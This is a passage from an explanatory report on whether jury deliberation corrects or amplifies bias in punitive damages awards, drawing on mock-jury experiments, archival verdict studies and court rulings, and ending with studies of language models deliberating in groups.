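| Boyd's pain and suffering | A quarter of jurors heard a request | 67 percent (trimmed mean) |
| Punishment in the five Phoenix cases with the highest awards | None beyond compensation and profits | About 400 percent (median) |

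When jurors have bills or an expert's calculation, they can check a call for a higher award against that evidence. Without it, they have less reason to settle on any particular figure. But a lack of guidance cannot fully explain the shift, because jurors in the milder Phoenix cases had equally little guidance and discussion barely changed their awards. A large shift may require both serious misconduct and a lack of guidance about the amount.

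The experiments also differed in how much time and evidence jurors had. The half-hour limit in Phoenix was typical for mock juries, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001). Diamond and Salerno report that real juries discuss the case for longer before voting when the trial has been longer. More discussion could expose weak arguments for a high award, or it could give outraged jurors more time to persuade the others. The beryllium trial shows that awards can rise even after hours of testimony, but no experiment has varied only the length of the trial.

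Fixing compensation at $200,000 may also have contributed to the shift. Phoenix jurors who grew angrier during the discussion, or felt sorrier for the victim, could express this only through punitive damages. Jurors in Boyd's case could also award more for his pain and suffering. In the price-fixing case, compensation was the only sum the jury set, and Diamond and Salerno suggest that jurors who cannot award punitive damages may add some punishment to compensation. Jurors could therefore have intended part of the 26 percent increase in that case as punishment, especially since deliberation made them think the defendants more blameworthy.

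## Whether deliberation corrects the biases jurors bring

In Diamond and Casper's price-fixing study, juries blamed the defendants more after deliberating than their members had before. The discussion may have helped jurors understand the evidence or strengthened a prejudice most of them already held. Either could raise blame or awards, so an increase alone doesn't show which happened.

### Random error, shared bias and a biased minority

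Suppose the right penalty for a company is $1 million. Six jurors who make only random errors might write $600,000, $800,000, $900,000, $1.1 million, $1.2 million and $1.4 million. The high and low figures offset each other, and the median is $1 million.

If all six also resent large companies and double their figures, the median doubles to $2 million. If only two of them feel this way, and they raise their figures from $900,000 and $1.2 million to $10 million each, the median rises to just $1.25 million.

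Taking the median removes much of the random error and limits the influence of a biased minority, but it does not correct a bias that everyone shares. Discussion could do better than the median if one juror noticed the shared prejudice and talked the others out of it, or worse if the two resentful jurors won over the other four.

### How majority rule strengthens a shared bias

Voting can make a shared bias worse even if nobody says anything persuasive. Suppose six jurors must choose between two answers, and each independently leans toward the wrong one with probability 0.6. The probability that exactly *k* of them are wrong is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from six, times 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(6−*k*).

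| Jurors who lean the wrong way | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 17.9 percent |
| 3 (a tie) | 27.6 percent |
| 4 | 31.1 percent |
| 5 | 18.7 percent |
| 6 | 4.7 percent |

If each of six jurors independently has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong 54.4 percent of the time and right 17.9 percent of the time. If a coin flip settles the ties, the jury is wrong 68 percent of the time, and a jury of twelve would be wrong 75 percent of the time. Juries do better than single jurors when their members are usually right. If each juror has a 60 percent chance of being right, a jury of six is right 68 percent of the time.

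*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) compares this to flipping a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One flip often comes up tails, but a thousand flips will almost certainly produce more heads than tails. The paper also cites the 1992 US presidential election, in which Clinton's 6-point lead over Bush in the popular vote became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

Real juries tend to follow their majorities. In a 1960s study described by Devine and colleagues, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct their first ballots. The side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. Jurors may have talked before that vote, and they all saw the same trial, so their errors are not independent, contrary to what the calculation assumes. But the result suggests that once most jurors lean one way, further discussion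 seldom changes the outcome.

### When groups reduce bias and when they amplify it

Majority rule is only one way for a group to combine its members' views. Kerr and his co-authors used James Davis's model, the social decision scheme, which gives the probability of each group decision for every possible initial split. The table shows the results of several schemes for the same six-person jury, with each member leaning the wrong way with probability 0.6.

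| How the group decides | Chance that the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each side's chance of winning matches its share of members | 60 percent |
| The majority wins, and a coin flip settles ties | 68 percent |
| Any answer with at least one supporter is equally likely to win | 52 percent |
| The right answer wins if even one member supports it | 5 percent |
| The wrong answer wins if even one member supports it | Over 99 percent |

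One supporter of the right answer may be enough for a group to solve a simple mathematics problem, because the others can follow the proof. Persuading the others this way requires the members to share a standard for recognising a good answer, and that standard may be mistaken. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who thought it plainly correct that everything revolved around the earth.

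An experiment by Scott Tindale and colleagues on the conjunction error, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, shows how a mistaken standard can mislead a group. Four-person groups that began with two members right and two wrong made the error 69 percent of the time. Even groups whose four members had all answered correctly on their own made it 37 percent of the time. Across all the starting splits, the reported figures imply an error rate of about 66 percent for individuals and 73 percent for groups, so the wrong answer evidently sounded more convincing in discussion.

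Discussion can also correct a bias. In a 1990 experiment that the review describes, people judged whether someone's behaviour reflected their character or the situation. If most people act the same way in a situation, the situation is more likely to be the cause. Individuals ignored information about how many others had acted that way, but groups used it. Reading a transcript of another group's discussion had the same effect, so the improvement seems to have come from the arguments rather than pressure to agree.

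Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared bias in individuals and groups. These covered 15 biases, seven of them in only one study each. Groups amplified the bias somewhat more often than they reduced it or left it unchanged, but no result predominated. Some apparent reductions may be statistical artefacts, because 240 people form only 40 six-person groups, and a bias that is detectable in 240 individuals could easily go undetected in 40 groups. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* also reports mixed results from experiments on probability problems. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

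### Jurors who use information they should ignore

Researchers need a standard of comparison to call a judgment biased. Sometimes that standard is the right answer. When they don't know the right answer, they can give two groups the same case but change a detail that should make no difference, such as the defendant's looks. If the verdicts differ, the detail has biased them. Researchers can also look for the opposite failure, in which people ignore information they should use.

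In 1990, MacCoun tested the effect of a defendant's looks with four-person mock juries. Individual jurors convicted an unattractive defendant 12 percentage points more often than an attractive one, and juries did so 18 points more often. Majority rule could widen the gap in this way even if no one mentioned the defendant's appearance.

The effect of majority rule also depends on how strong the case is. Suppose damaging news coverage raises the share of jurors who would convict from 45 to 55 percent. In six-person juries that follow the majority and settle ties by coin flip, the coverage raises the conviction rate by about 19 points. If the evidence is weak and the coverage raises the share of jurors from 5 to 15 percent, the conviction rate rises by only about 2.5 points, because hardly any jury has a majority for conviction.

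Majority rule could also explain a well-known case in which deliberation reduced bias. In a 1978 experiment, Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller had twelve-person juries discuss an attempted manslaughter trial for ten minutes. Before the discussion, jurors thought the defendant guiltier if his own lawyer had behaved obnoxiously than if the prosecutor had. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan argued that jurors talk mostly about the evidence, so personal irritations influence them less. But Kaplan and Miller made the case against the defendant either strong or weak, and majority rule would shrink the bias in both versions. Testing Kaplan's explanation would require a closely balanced case, in which majority rule should make the bias larger.

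### The 121 Denver juries and their critics

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1998), in *Study of Juror and Jury Judgments in Civil Cases*, looked for errors in decisions about whether to punish a company at all. Each of their 121 juries, recruited around Denver, watched a video summary of one of four real cases, along with instructions on when the law allows punitive damages. The decision in each case depended on whether the company had been reckless or merely negligent.

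According to the researchers, judges had concluded that none of the four cases warranted punitive damages. Feigenson reports that 58 percent of the mock juries still voted to award them, or 67 percent of those that reached a verdict. The researchers attributed this partly to jurors' failure to consider all the conditions the law requires.

Vidmar objected in 1999 that the experiment had asked jurors to decide questions of law, which belong to the judge. He also wrote that in two of the four cases it was wrong to suggest that trial judges had agreed punitive damages were inappropriate. If judges disagree about a case, a jury's disagreement with the final ruling is weak evidence that the jury erred.

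MacCoun (1999), in *Epistemological Dilemmas in the Assessment of Legal Decision Making*, thought Vidmar's main argument had merit. He found comparisons between mock verdicts and an outside standard unconvincing because they are inherently ambiguous, and he thought this regrettable for the whole field. A difference between a jury and an appeals court could mean that either was wrong, or that they had answered different questions.

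The researchers had partly anticipated this. In a passage Feigenson quotes, they accept that the higher courts may have been wrong and say they cared more about whether jurors had considered the necessary conditions. This is a better standard, because a jury that never discusses whether the company knew of the danger has skipped a step, whatever its verdict. The study is fair evidence that half a dozen people can deliberate without reminding each other of the instructions, but much weaker evidence that 58 percent of the juries reached the wrong result.

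Feigenson identifies four standards in the book that reprints this research: what a judge would decide, what the legal rules require, what would most efficiently deter misconduct, and what psychologists consider rational. Each can be appropriate, but they can conflict. Juries may also legitimately bring to a case values that judges do not express.

### Hindsight and the hope for better discussion

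Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. It matters for punitive damages because jurors must judge a company's decision by what it could have known at the time, but they always know someone was hurt.

Reid Hastie and the economist Kip Viscusi tested this with a case about a hazardous stretch of railway track. Some participants did not know of any accident and decided whether the railway should have to repair the track. Others learned that an accident had occurred and decided whether punitive damages were warranted. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, give the results:

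| | Would require repairs, no accident known | Would award punitive damages after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Jury-eligible citizens | 33 percent | 67 percent |

The two columns come from different questions, so the increases do not measure only the effect of hindsight. In reply to such criticisms, Hastie and Viscusi said that judges and citizens were asked the same two questions and that the increase was larger for citizens.

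Neither group deliberated. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that studies without deliberation could not justify taking punitive damages away from juries. Jurors usually have to explain their figures to people with very different ones, which might itself offset some biases. A judge could also warn them about hindsight and ask them to discuss it. Lempert noted that training can reduce some errors of reasoning, as graduate study in psychology and medicine does.

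Hastie and Viscusi agreed that the lack of deliberation was a reason for caution. But they said that research "consistently supports" the view that deliberation is unlikely to remedy a powerful individual bias, citing Kerr and colleagues' review among other evidence. The review does not show such consistency. It lists one study of hindsight in groups, which found them slightly less susceptible than individuals. A slight reduction is compatible with Hastie and Viscusi's claim that deliberation would not cure hindsight bias, but it suggests that deliberation makes some difference. Lempert's proposal that jurors be warned and then discuss the warning needs a separate test. An earlier experiment found that a simple warning from a judge did not help, but its jurors did not deliberate either.

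### Race, politics and like-minded groups

In 2009 Mona Lynch and Craig Haney reported an experiment on death sentences. Jury-eligible adults saw one of four versions of a simulated sentencing trial, which differed in whether the defendant and the victim were Black or white. Each participant privately chose a sentence and then deliberated in a group of four to seven people. Deliberation made jurors more likely to choose death. It also increased white jurors' tendency to sentence Black defendants to death more often than white ones. Jurors understood the instructions poorly, and deliberation did not improve their understanding.

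Race should not affect the sentence, so the researchers could identify a bias without knowing the right sentence for the crime. This makes the experiment stronger evidence that discussion can amplify prejudice than any rise in punitive awards is. The outcome may depend on who is in the group and how many members share the prejudice, so the experiment does not show that discussion always amplifies it.

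In 2007, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied the political views of 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) recounts that liberal participants moved further left and conservative ones further right. The opinions participants gave anonymously after the discussion had become more extreme too, so they had changed their own minds. The Phoenix experiment could not establish this about its jurors.

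There is no agreed right answer on affirmative action to check either city's views against. But the two cities moved apart on the same questions, so if a right position exists on that scale, at most one city can have moved closer to it. Discussion among like-minded people is evidently not a dependable way to reach the right position.

Jurors assigned at random from a whole county are more varied than either set of Colorado groups. That variety should help deliberation correct a bias that divides the population, but it would help less with a view that nearly everyone holds, such as sympathy for an injured person suing a large company.

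Fulay and Roy tried using a language model to supply missing views at a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 participants had chosen to attend, and most already cared about the subject. The model processed their conversations and generated fictional people whom the decisions might affect, such as the owner of a small local business, along with objections they might raise. Several groups then proposed questions about the cost to small businesses. The students' average rating of their own empathy for people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11.

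The study had no comparison group, and the students had other discussions that day, so the software may not have caused the change. Some students also worried that invented people would become a poor substitute for real ones. Still, the results suggest that a group will discuss an objection if it is raised. Fulay and Roy also cite recent work in which like-minded groups became less polarized when their discussion was suitably structured.

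### Leniency in criminal juries

In a 1988 review of leniency in criminal juries, MacCoun and Kerr found that juries that began evenly split were about four times as likely to acquit as to convict. This leniency shift arises because a group of jurors who favour acquittal wins more often than an equally large group that favours conviction.

MacCoun and Kerr traced the shift toward acquittal to the requirement that guilt be proved beyond reasonable doubt. They gave some mock juries this standard and others the civil one, under which jurors side with the more likely account. The advantage for acquittal appeared only under the criminal standard.

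Kalven and Zeisel's comparison of juries with judges also found more leniency than severity. According to Devine and colleagues, the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78 percent of about 3,500 civil and criminal trials. The jury was more lenient in 19 percent and more severe in 3 percent. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of discussion, because jurors may have been more lenient than judges before deliberating.

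The reasonable-doubt rule gives jurors a way to handle disagreement. A juror who wants to acquit does not have to prove that the defendant is innocent and only needs to point out a reasonable doubt, because the judge has already told the jury that such a doubt requires acquittal. Since the law prescribes the leniency shift, Kerr and his co-authors decline to call it a bias.

The rule protects innocent people from conviction, but it also leads juries to acquit some guilty ones. Prejudice can weaken its effect. In a 1990 mock-jury experiment by Geoffrey Kramer, Kerr and John Carroll, evenly split juries that had seen little emotional news coverage of the crime produced two acquittals, no convictions and nine deadlocks. After highly emotional coverage, such juries produced four acquittals, six convictions and eight deadlocks. These numbers are small, but they suggest that upset jurors may be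 less willing to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt.

When jurors disagree about the amount of punitive damages, the law does not favour the lower figure. The burden of proof applies to whether the defendant deserves punishment but not to the amount, so a juror who prefers $500,000 to $5 million cannot appeal to it. Legislatures could change this, for example by having judges tell jurors to award no more than the smallest sum that all of them consider sufficient to punish and deter. This would probably lower awards, but it would improve them only if the lower sums were right.

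### Testing for bias without a correct award

The Phoenix experiment had no standard for a correct award, so it cannot show whether the severity shift corrected a bias or added to one. Even if higher awards are easier to argue for, the shift could have done either, because the side with the easier argument may also be right.

The evidence that deliberation fails to correct bias is stronger where researchers have varied something that should not matter. Groups have done no better than individuals, or have done worse, in resisting the influence of race, a defendant's looks and some reasoning errors. But they have done better than individuals with hindsight and with information about other people's behaviour, so deliberation does not always fail to correct bias. Most of the individual findings rest on one or two experiments.

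Researchers could use the same method for dollar awards. Mock jurors award more when the plaintiff comes from their own community, though where an injured person lives should not affect how much a company deserves to be punished. An experiment could give half the juries a local plaintiff and half a distant one, then measure the percentage difference in awards between the two groups before and after discussion. The change in that difference would show whether deliberation had amplified or reduced the bias, even if every jury's award had risen.

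## Evidence from real verdicts, and how courts treated the research

Court records cover thousands of real verdicts, but researchers cannot use them to test the severity shift directly. A court file normally gives the type of case, the parties, and the compensatory and punitive awards, but not the sums that jurors privately favoured before they deliberated. Each case also usually goes to only one jury, so researchers cannot see what a second jury would have awarded on the same facts.

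Researchers can still use the records to study how often juries award punitive damages, how closely those awards track compensatory damages, and how much of an award remains after review. On these measures, real juries appear more consistent than mock juries. Researchers disagreed about whether this contradicted the experiments, and Exxon's funding of one side later became an issue in the Supreme Court.

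### How often juries punish, and how much

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 356 civil trials ended with punitive damages in 2001. The median award was $50,000. Forty-one awards reached $1 million, and nine reached $10 million. In *Punitive Damage Awards in Financial Injury Jury Verdicts*, Moller, Pace and Carroll (1997) reported that under 4 percent of civil jury verdicts included punitive damages. In contractual and commercial disputes, the share was about one in seven.

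Vidmar and Mary Rose studied 270 punitive awards made in Florida between 1988 and 2000. The table gives medians for some of their categories, in 1999 dollars.

| Type of case | Awards | Median punitive award | Median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents | 63 | $21,579 | 0.1 |
| Fraud and other financial harm | 47 | $318,055 | 1.0 |
| Assaults | 43 | $59,832 | 0.4 |
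| Defective products | 20 | $666,936 | 0.8 |
| Professional negligence | 12 | $1,006,172 | 2.5 |
| All 270 awards | 270 | $151,871 | 0.7 |

Vidmar considers these figures evidence against the view that juries are unreliable and hostile to business. He also notes that when plaintiffs sued a company and an individual together, juries often made the company pay compensation, but in 36 percent of those cases they awarded punitive damages only against the individual.

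But modest awards do not rule out a severity shift. An award of $150,000 could be the amount the median juror wanted before deliberating, or three times that amount. In Phoenix, discussion raised awards most in serious cases against large companies, and few of the Florida cases were like that. Only 20 of the Florida awards concerned defective products, and most of those were asbestos claims from the early 1990s.

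### Predicting punishment from compensation

The main evidence that real punitive awards are orderly is their correlation with compensatory awards. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues, 1997) found a strong correlation in a year of jury trials in 45 populous counties, and the same pattern in 25 years of awards from California and Cook County, Illinois.

In *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (2002), Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues found that compensation accounted for 46 percent of the variation in juries' punitive awards in 1996 trials, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their equation implies that when compensation doubles, the typical punitive award rises by about 90 percent.

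The spread is still wide in plain dollars, which Sunstein and colleagues consider the relevant scale. If compensation is $500,000, for example, about 5 percent of punitive awards will be $10,000 or less, and another 5 percent will be $6.5 million or more.

Eisenberg and colleagues found that the 1996 awards were approximately log-normal. If that also holds here, a rough calculation from the two limits gives a median of about $255,000, with the middle 80 percent of awards running from about $20,000 to $3.2 million. The top of that range is about 155 times the bottom, compared with about 52 times for deliberating juries in Phoenix. Real awards should vary more, because cases with equal compensation can involve very different conduct, but the comparison gives no reason to think that real juries are more consistent than mock ones.

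The experiments also held the best predictor, the compensatory award, constant at $200,000 for every company. Schkade and colleagues pointed out that "predictability" has several meanings. Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether the characteristics of a case predict its award, while the experiments measured whether one jury's award predicts another's on the same facts. A company may instead want to know how much it is likely to have to pay when something goes wrong. That depends on both kinds of predictability and on whether a jury will punish it at all.

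The correlation in court records may overstate how much the facts of a case determine the punishment. The same jury often sets both sums, and a jury inclined toward large sums may make both awards large. The two awards would then be correlated even among juries that heard identical evidence. But Diamond and Salerno note that archives include few details about the evidence, so researchers may underestimate how much it explains. For example, a database might record that a case involved fraud, but not how long the fraud lasted or whom it hurt.

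A few extreme awards can also hide a pattern. Sunstein and Judy Shih studied published sexual harassment cases and could not connect the awards to any features of the cases. After obtaining the manuscript, Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that the apparent randomness depended on a handful of awards. Punitive and compensatory damages in these cases were significantly related on a logarithmic scale. They added that published opinions tend to overstate punitive awards, so even a complete set would not represent ordinary verdicts.

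### Incoherent jurors in a coherent system

Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells tried to explain how the experiments and the evidence from real verdicts could both be right in *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages* (2002). They were responding to *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, in which Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues had found that people judge a case differently when they see it beside a case of another kind. They accepted those experiments as sound, but asked why the legal system is not close to collapse if people cannot turn moral judgments into numbers consistently. Courts turn moral judgments into numbers every day, in prison sentences as well as damages, and people can still plan their lives around the law.

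They answered that legal systems, like medicine and engineering, find ways to limit the effects of poor individual judgment. They also thought that the public exaggerates the problem. News outlets report shocking awards and leave out the sensible ones and the later reductions, so people judge the system by the cases that come to mind most easily.

Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells also looked for the experimental effect in real awards. Jurors usually decide one case, while judges see many kinds of cases. If judges compare these cases, the type of case should affect their punitive awards more than it affects juries' awards. In the experiments, people punished a company more for an injury after seeing a financial case, so judges should also award higher punitive damages than juries do, relative to compensation, in bodily injury cases.

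Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) report in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* that these predictions held. Juries' ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was about the same in injury and non-injury cases, but judges' ratio was much higher in injury cases. They welcomed the result but noted that nobody had shown that judges actually compare cases in this way. Judges and juries also hear different cases, which could produce such a difference even if judges make no comparisons.

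In the same reply, Sunstein and colleagues distinguished predictability from coherence. They call a set of awards coherent if people would still endorse it after seeing the cases side by side. If juries use compensation as an anchor, punitive awards will be higher for commercial fraud than for injuries, because compensation tends to be higher in fraud cases, even if people consider the injuries more outrageous. An analyst could predict that pattern perfectly, but the jurors who created it might still reject it after comparing the cases.

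The Florida figures may illustrate this. The median punitive award for fraud and other financial harm was more than five times the median for assault, though many people would consider the assaults worse. The difference is not necessarily a mistake, because people who commit assault are often poorer than companies that commit fraud and may also face criminal punishment.

Sunstein and colleagues also denied that incoherence would cause a public outcry. They imagined a presidential candidate proving in a speech that punitive awards in some types of cases were far too low compared with those in others, and doubted that voters would care. If they are right, the absence of public anger is weak evidence that the awards make sense.

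### Comparing judges with juries

Trial judges usually decide alone, so comparing their awards with those of juries may give some indication of the effect of deliberation. In the 1996 data, juries made 121 punitive awards and judges made 55. The median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.50 for juries and 0.58 for judges, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a logarithmic scale, compensatory damages accounted for 67 percent of the variation in judges' punitive awards and 46 percent of the variation in juries' awards, which were more spread out at a given level of compensation. Eisenberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that very few jury awards were higher than a judge might have given in a similar case.

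If discussion alone multiplied punitive damages by five, juries should have had much higher ratios than judges. These figures are therefore evidence against a large shift in ordinary cases, but the evidence is weak because the ratio would stay the same if discussion raised compensatory and punitive damages by the same proportion, and because judges have training and experience that jurors lack.

Juries and judges also hear different cases. Plaintiffs demand more money in cases that go to juries, and injury cases go to juries more often than contract cases do. Plaintiffs won 62 percent of judge trials but only 47 percent of jury trials. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that judges may be more sympathetic to plaintiffs, or that plaintiffs may take weaker cases to juries because they mistakenly believe jurors will favour them.

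Hersch and Viscusi (2004), in *Punitive Damages*, used the same 1996 survey and reached the opposite conclusion, that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages and awarded larger amounts. The comparison between judges and juries depends on how researchers treat Harris County, Texas, where the survey sampled only some of the trials. With that county included and the sample weighted, judges awarded punitive damages in 5.5 percent of the cases that plaintiffs won, and juries in 4.4 percent. Without it, the figures were 3.2 percent for judges and 4.0 percent for juries.

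A larger analysis by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues covered trials from 1992, 1996 and 2001. Judges and juries awarded punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensatory damages, and the level of awards did not rise over the period. Juries awarded them more often than judges did in financial injury cases.

### Settlements and reductions

Most lawsuits settle, so verdicts are not a representative sample of disputes. A company that expects a jury to be furious has a strong reason to settle before trial. If many companies do this, verdict records will be missing the most outrageous cases, which are the ones in which the Phoenix juries raised awards most. Outrageous cases could instead be overrepresented if companies with little to fear settle cheaply and only bitter disputes reach a jury. Verdict records alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

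Later reductions widen the gap between what a jury awards and what a company pays. Vidmar cites Viscusi's 1991 finding that plaintiffs in product liability cases received 29 percent of the original punitive award, because courts cut awards and companies negotiated discounts for prompt payment. In Florida, at least half of the twenty largest awards ended in a reduced payment or none. Six of those twenty were against defendants who had no lawyer, and a seventh was against a bankrupt company facing criminal charges.

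Some well-known awards fell sharply.

| Case | Jury's punitive award | Amount after review |
|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), fire in a Ford Pinto | $125 million | $3.5 million |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), insurer's refusal to settle a claim | $145 million | About $9 million, set by a Utah court in 2004 |
| *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), Alaskan oil spill | $5 billion | About $500 million |
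| *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), talcum powder | $4.14 billion | About $1.6 billion |
| Sandy Hook family's Texas suit against Alex Jones (2026), defamation | $45.2 million | $1.5 million |

These examples are not a fair sample, since cases often become well known because a court cut the award. They also involve different kinds of review. Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages* reproduces the opinion in the Ford case, where the trial judge would have ordered a new trial unless the plaintiff gave up most of the award. In the Jones case, a statutory cap reduced the award. In the talcum powder case, more than a billion dollars survived an appeal.

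Hersch and Viscusi collected 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95 percent of them. The awards were not significantly correlated with compensatory damages, but selecting cases by the size of the punitive award tends to weaken that correlation. A case with low compensatory damages qualifies only if the punitive award is extraordinarily large relative to them, while a case with high compensatory damages can qualify with an ordinary ratio between the two. The collection is therefore good evidence that juries sometimes award enormous sums, but it is a poor guide to how they usually set awards.

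Defenders of juries cite the reductions as evidence that the system corrects its mistakes. Sunstein and colleagues reply that if courts reduce or overturn more than half of punitive awards, juries must often set them badly. They add that appeals cost money and delay justice. Judicial review also cannot make awards fully consistent, because judges cut excessive awards but seldom raise ones that are too low.

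### The research in court

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Five years later a federal jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. The company was still contesting that award when it paid for the Texas and Phoenix experiments, and Vidmar notes that Exxon cited research from the programme in its appeal.

The researchers disclosed Exxon's funding in both working papers and stated that the company bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. In 2002 the University of Chicago Press published the wider research programme as a book, *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, which recommended seriously considering a move away from juries towards civil fines, perhaps with a schedule of amounts.

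The Supreme Court had already cited the programme in *Cooper v. Leatherman* (2001), in a remark that did not decide the case. Some scholars had argued that, for deterrence, punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape liability. The Court answered that juries do not normally calibrate punishment so finely, citing an experiment in which people ignored the chance of detection, not the one on deliberation.

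Lower courts drew broader conclusions. In a 2002 tobacco case, Judge Jack Weinstein called the book "pathbreaking" and inferred from it that juries would set fairly uniform compensation but widely varying punitive damages, and that local juries would award more than a jury in a national class action. The Texas and Phoenix experiments could not support the prediction about compensation, because they fixed compensation at the same amount in every case.

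When large companies cited the research to the Supreme Court in *State Farm v. Campbell*, 21 social scientists and legal scholars filed a brief on the other side, arguing that the evidence did not justify the broad policy claims. Vidmar and Eisenberg drafted the brief. The Court threw out the $145 million punitive award and said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

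Exxon's case reached the Supreme Court in 2008, after an appeals court halved the award to $2.5 billion. In a footnote to *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, the Court acknowledged the mock-jury studies but declined to rely on them because Exxon had funded part of the research. It used an archival study by Eisenberg and others, which found a median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 0.62, a mean of 2.90 and a standard deviation of 13.81. The Court considered this spread too wide and, in this maritime case, limited punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages.

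Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) call this result paradoxical in *Variability in Punitive Damages*. The Court had accepted that empirical studies undercut much of the criticism of punitive damages, but then used figures from the scholars behind them as evidence that juries were unpredictable.

A standard deviation of ratios is a poor measure of how differently juries treat similar cases, because it combines cases with different conduct and one tiny compensatory award can dominate it. Vidmar mentions a jury that awarded $1 in compensation and $14,000 in punitive damages. In a sample of 270 cases, that verdict alone would raise the mean ratio by about 52. The experiments that the Court set aside dealt with this problem better, because many juries judged identical facts.

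### What the funding does and does not imply

Exxon's payment does not show that the data are wrong. The researchers assigned jurors to groups at random and published detailed results, including some that did not help the company, such as the finding that mock juries usually awarded nothing in mild cases. Diamond and Casper had also found, in a price-fixing study years before the Phoenix experiment, that deliberation raised awards.

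The researchers' statements of independence cover their analysis and conclusions, but not why Exxon chose to support this work. Vidmar asks how the company decided which studies to fund, but doesn't try to answer. If a company funded studies of jurors' mistakes and none of how well appeals courts correct them, judges would hear far more about the mistakes, however honest each study was. Funding could also influence which cases researchers write and which results they emphasise, even if nobody asks them to change anything.

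Feigenson refused to judge the book by its funding. He found most of its experimental results convincing and valuable, but thought its language and its neglect of evidence from real verdicts often made juries look worse than the data justified. Vidmar objected particularly to the book's claim that its results never disagreed with any statistical analysis of real verdicts. Eisenberg's work clearly challenged that claim. The book discussed that work, but Vidmar thought the book largely passed over the other archival studies.

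He had run mock jury experiments himself and did not reject them in general. He was concerned about ecological validity, which is how closely an experiment resembles the setting it is meant to represent. The Phoenix experiment only loosely resembled a real trial, and it ended when the jury agreed on a number. After a real jury agrees on an award, a judge reviews it, a legal cap may limit it, and the parties often appeal or negotiate.

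This matters more for the book's policy advice than for the severity shift. Random assignment and private judgments can show that discussion raised awards in Phoenix, whoever paid for the study. Deciding whether officials should replace juries requires comparing what companies would finally pay under each system. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, whose review Vidmar cites, called the proposal to remove juries premature for similar reasons. Sunstein was also more cautious at the end of the book, where he wrote that the findings "do not point directly to social reforms".

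## Experiments with groups of language models as jurors and judges

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to compare with one another than real juries. A researcher can give a model the same case a hundred times, record its answers before any discussion, and then have several models discuss it. Researchers have done this with moral dilemmas, criminal verdicts and the grading of other models' answers. But as of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published a test in which models set punitive damages in dollars, first alone and then in groups.

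### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

The closest parallel to the severity shift comes from a study of dilemmas about harming one person to help many, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave such dilemmas to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, rating the act each round and trying to reach a shared judgment. Each copy then privately gave a final rating.

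Groups found the harmful acts more acceptable than single models did. The difference was clear when the dilemma involved harming someone directly, but not when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch. For direct harm, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. For example, if a model working alone rated an act 5 or higher 40 percent of the time, a group member would do so about 55 percent of the time. Separate analyses of each model gave odds ratios from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 to 5.2 for Gemma 3. The effect for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three.

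All six models shifted in the same direction, much as dollar awards did in Phoenix. This could still be ordinary group polarization if the models already leaned towards accepting the harm. If they also shifted this way in dilemmas where they had leaned against accepting it, the effect would be closer to the severity shift.

Discussion can still expose copies of one model to new arguments, because each copy may produce different arguments despite having the same training. But the groups also generated six rounds of text before their final ratings, and the extra reasoning alone might have changed their answers. Asking a single model to reconsider its own answer six times would test this.

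Human groups also become more willing to accept such harms, and one experiment that Keshmirian and colleagues cite traced this to greater concern for consequences. The models followed no single pattern, though five of the six became significantly more accepting of direct harm on a separate questionnaire. The researchers also attribute the models' shift to greater impartiality between strangers and friends, but the coefficient for impartiality is negative for five of the six models in the table that reports both measures.

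Discussion can also move models beyond the range of their first answers, as it did with some Phoenix juries. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities for the most likely diseases, then revised them over five rounds after seeing one other copy's answer. In one run with Llama 3.1, the probability of the correct disease rose from 60 to 93 percent, although no copy had started that high.

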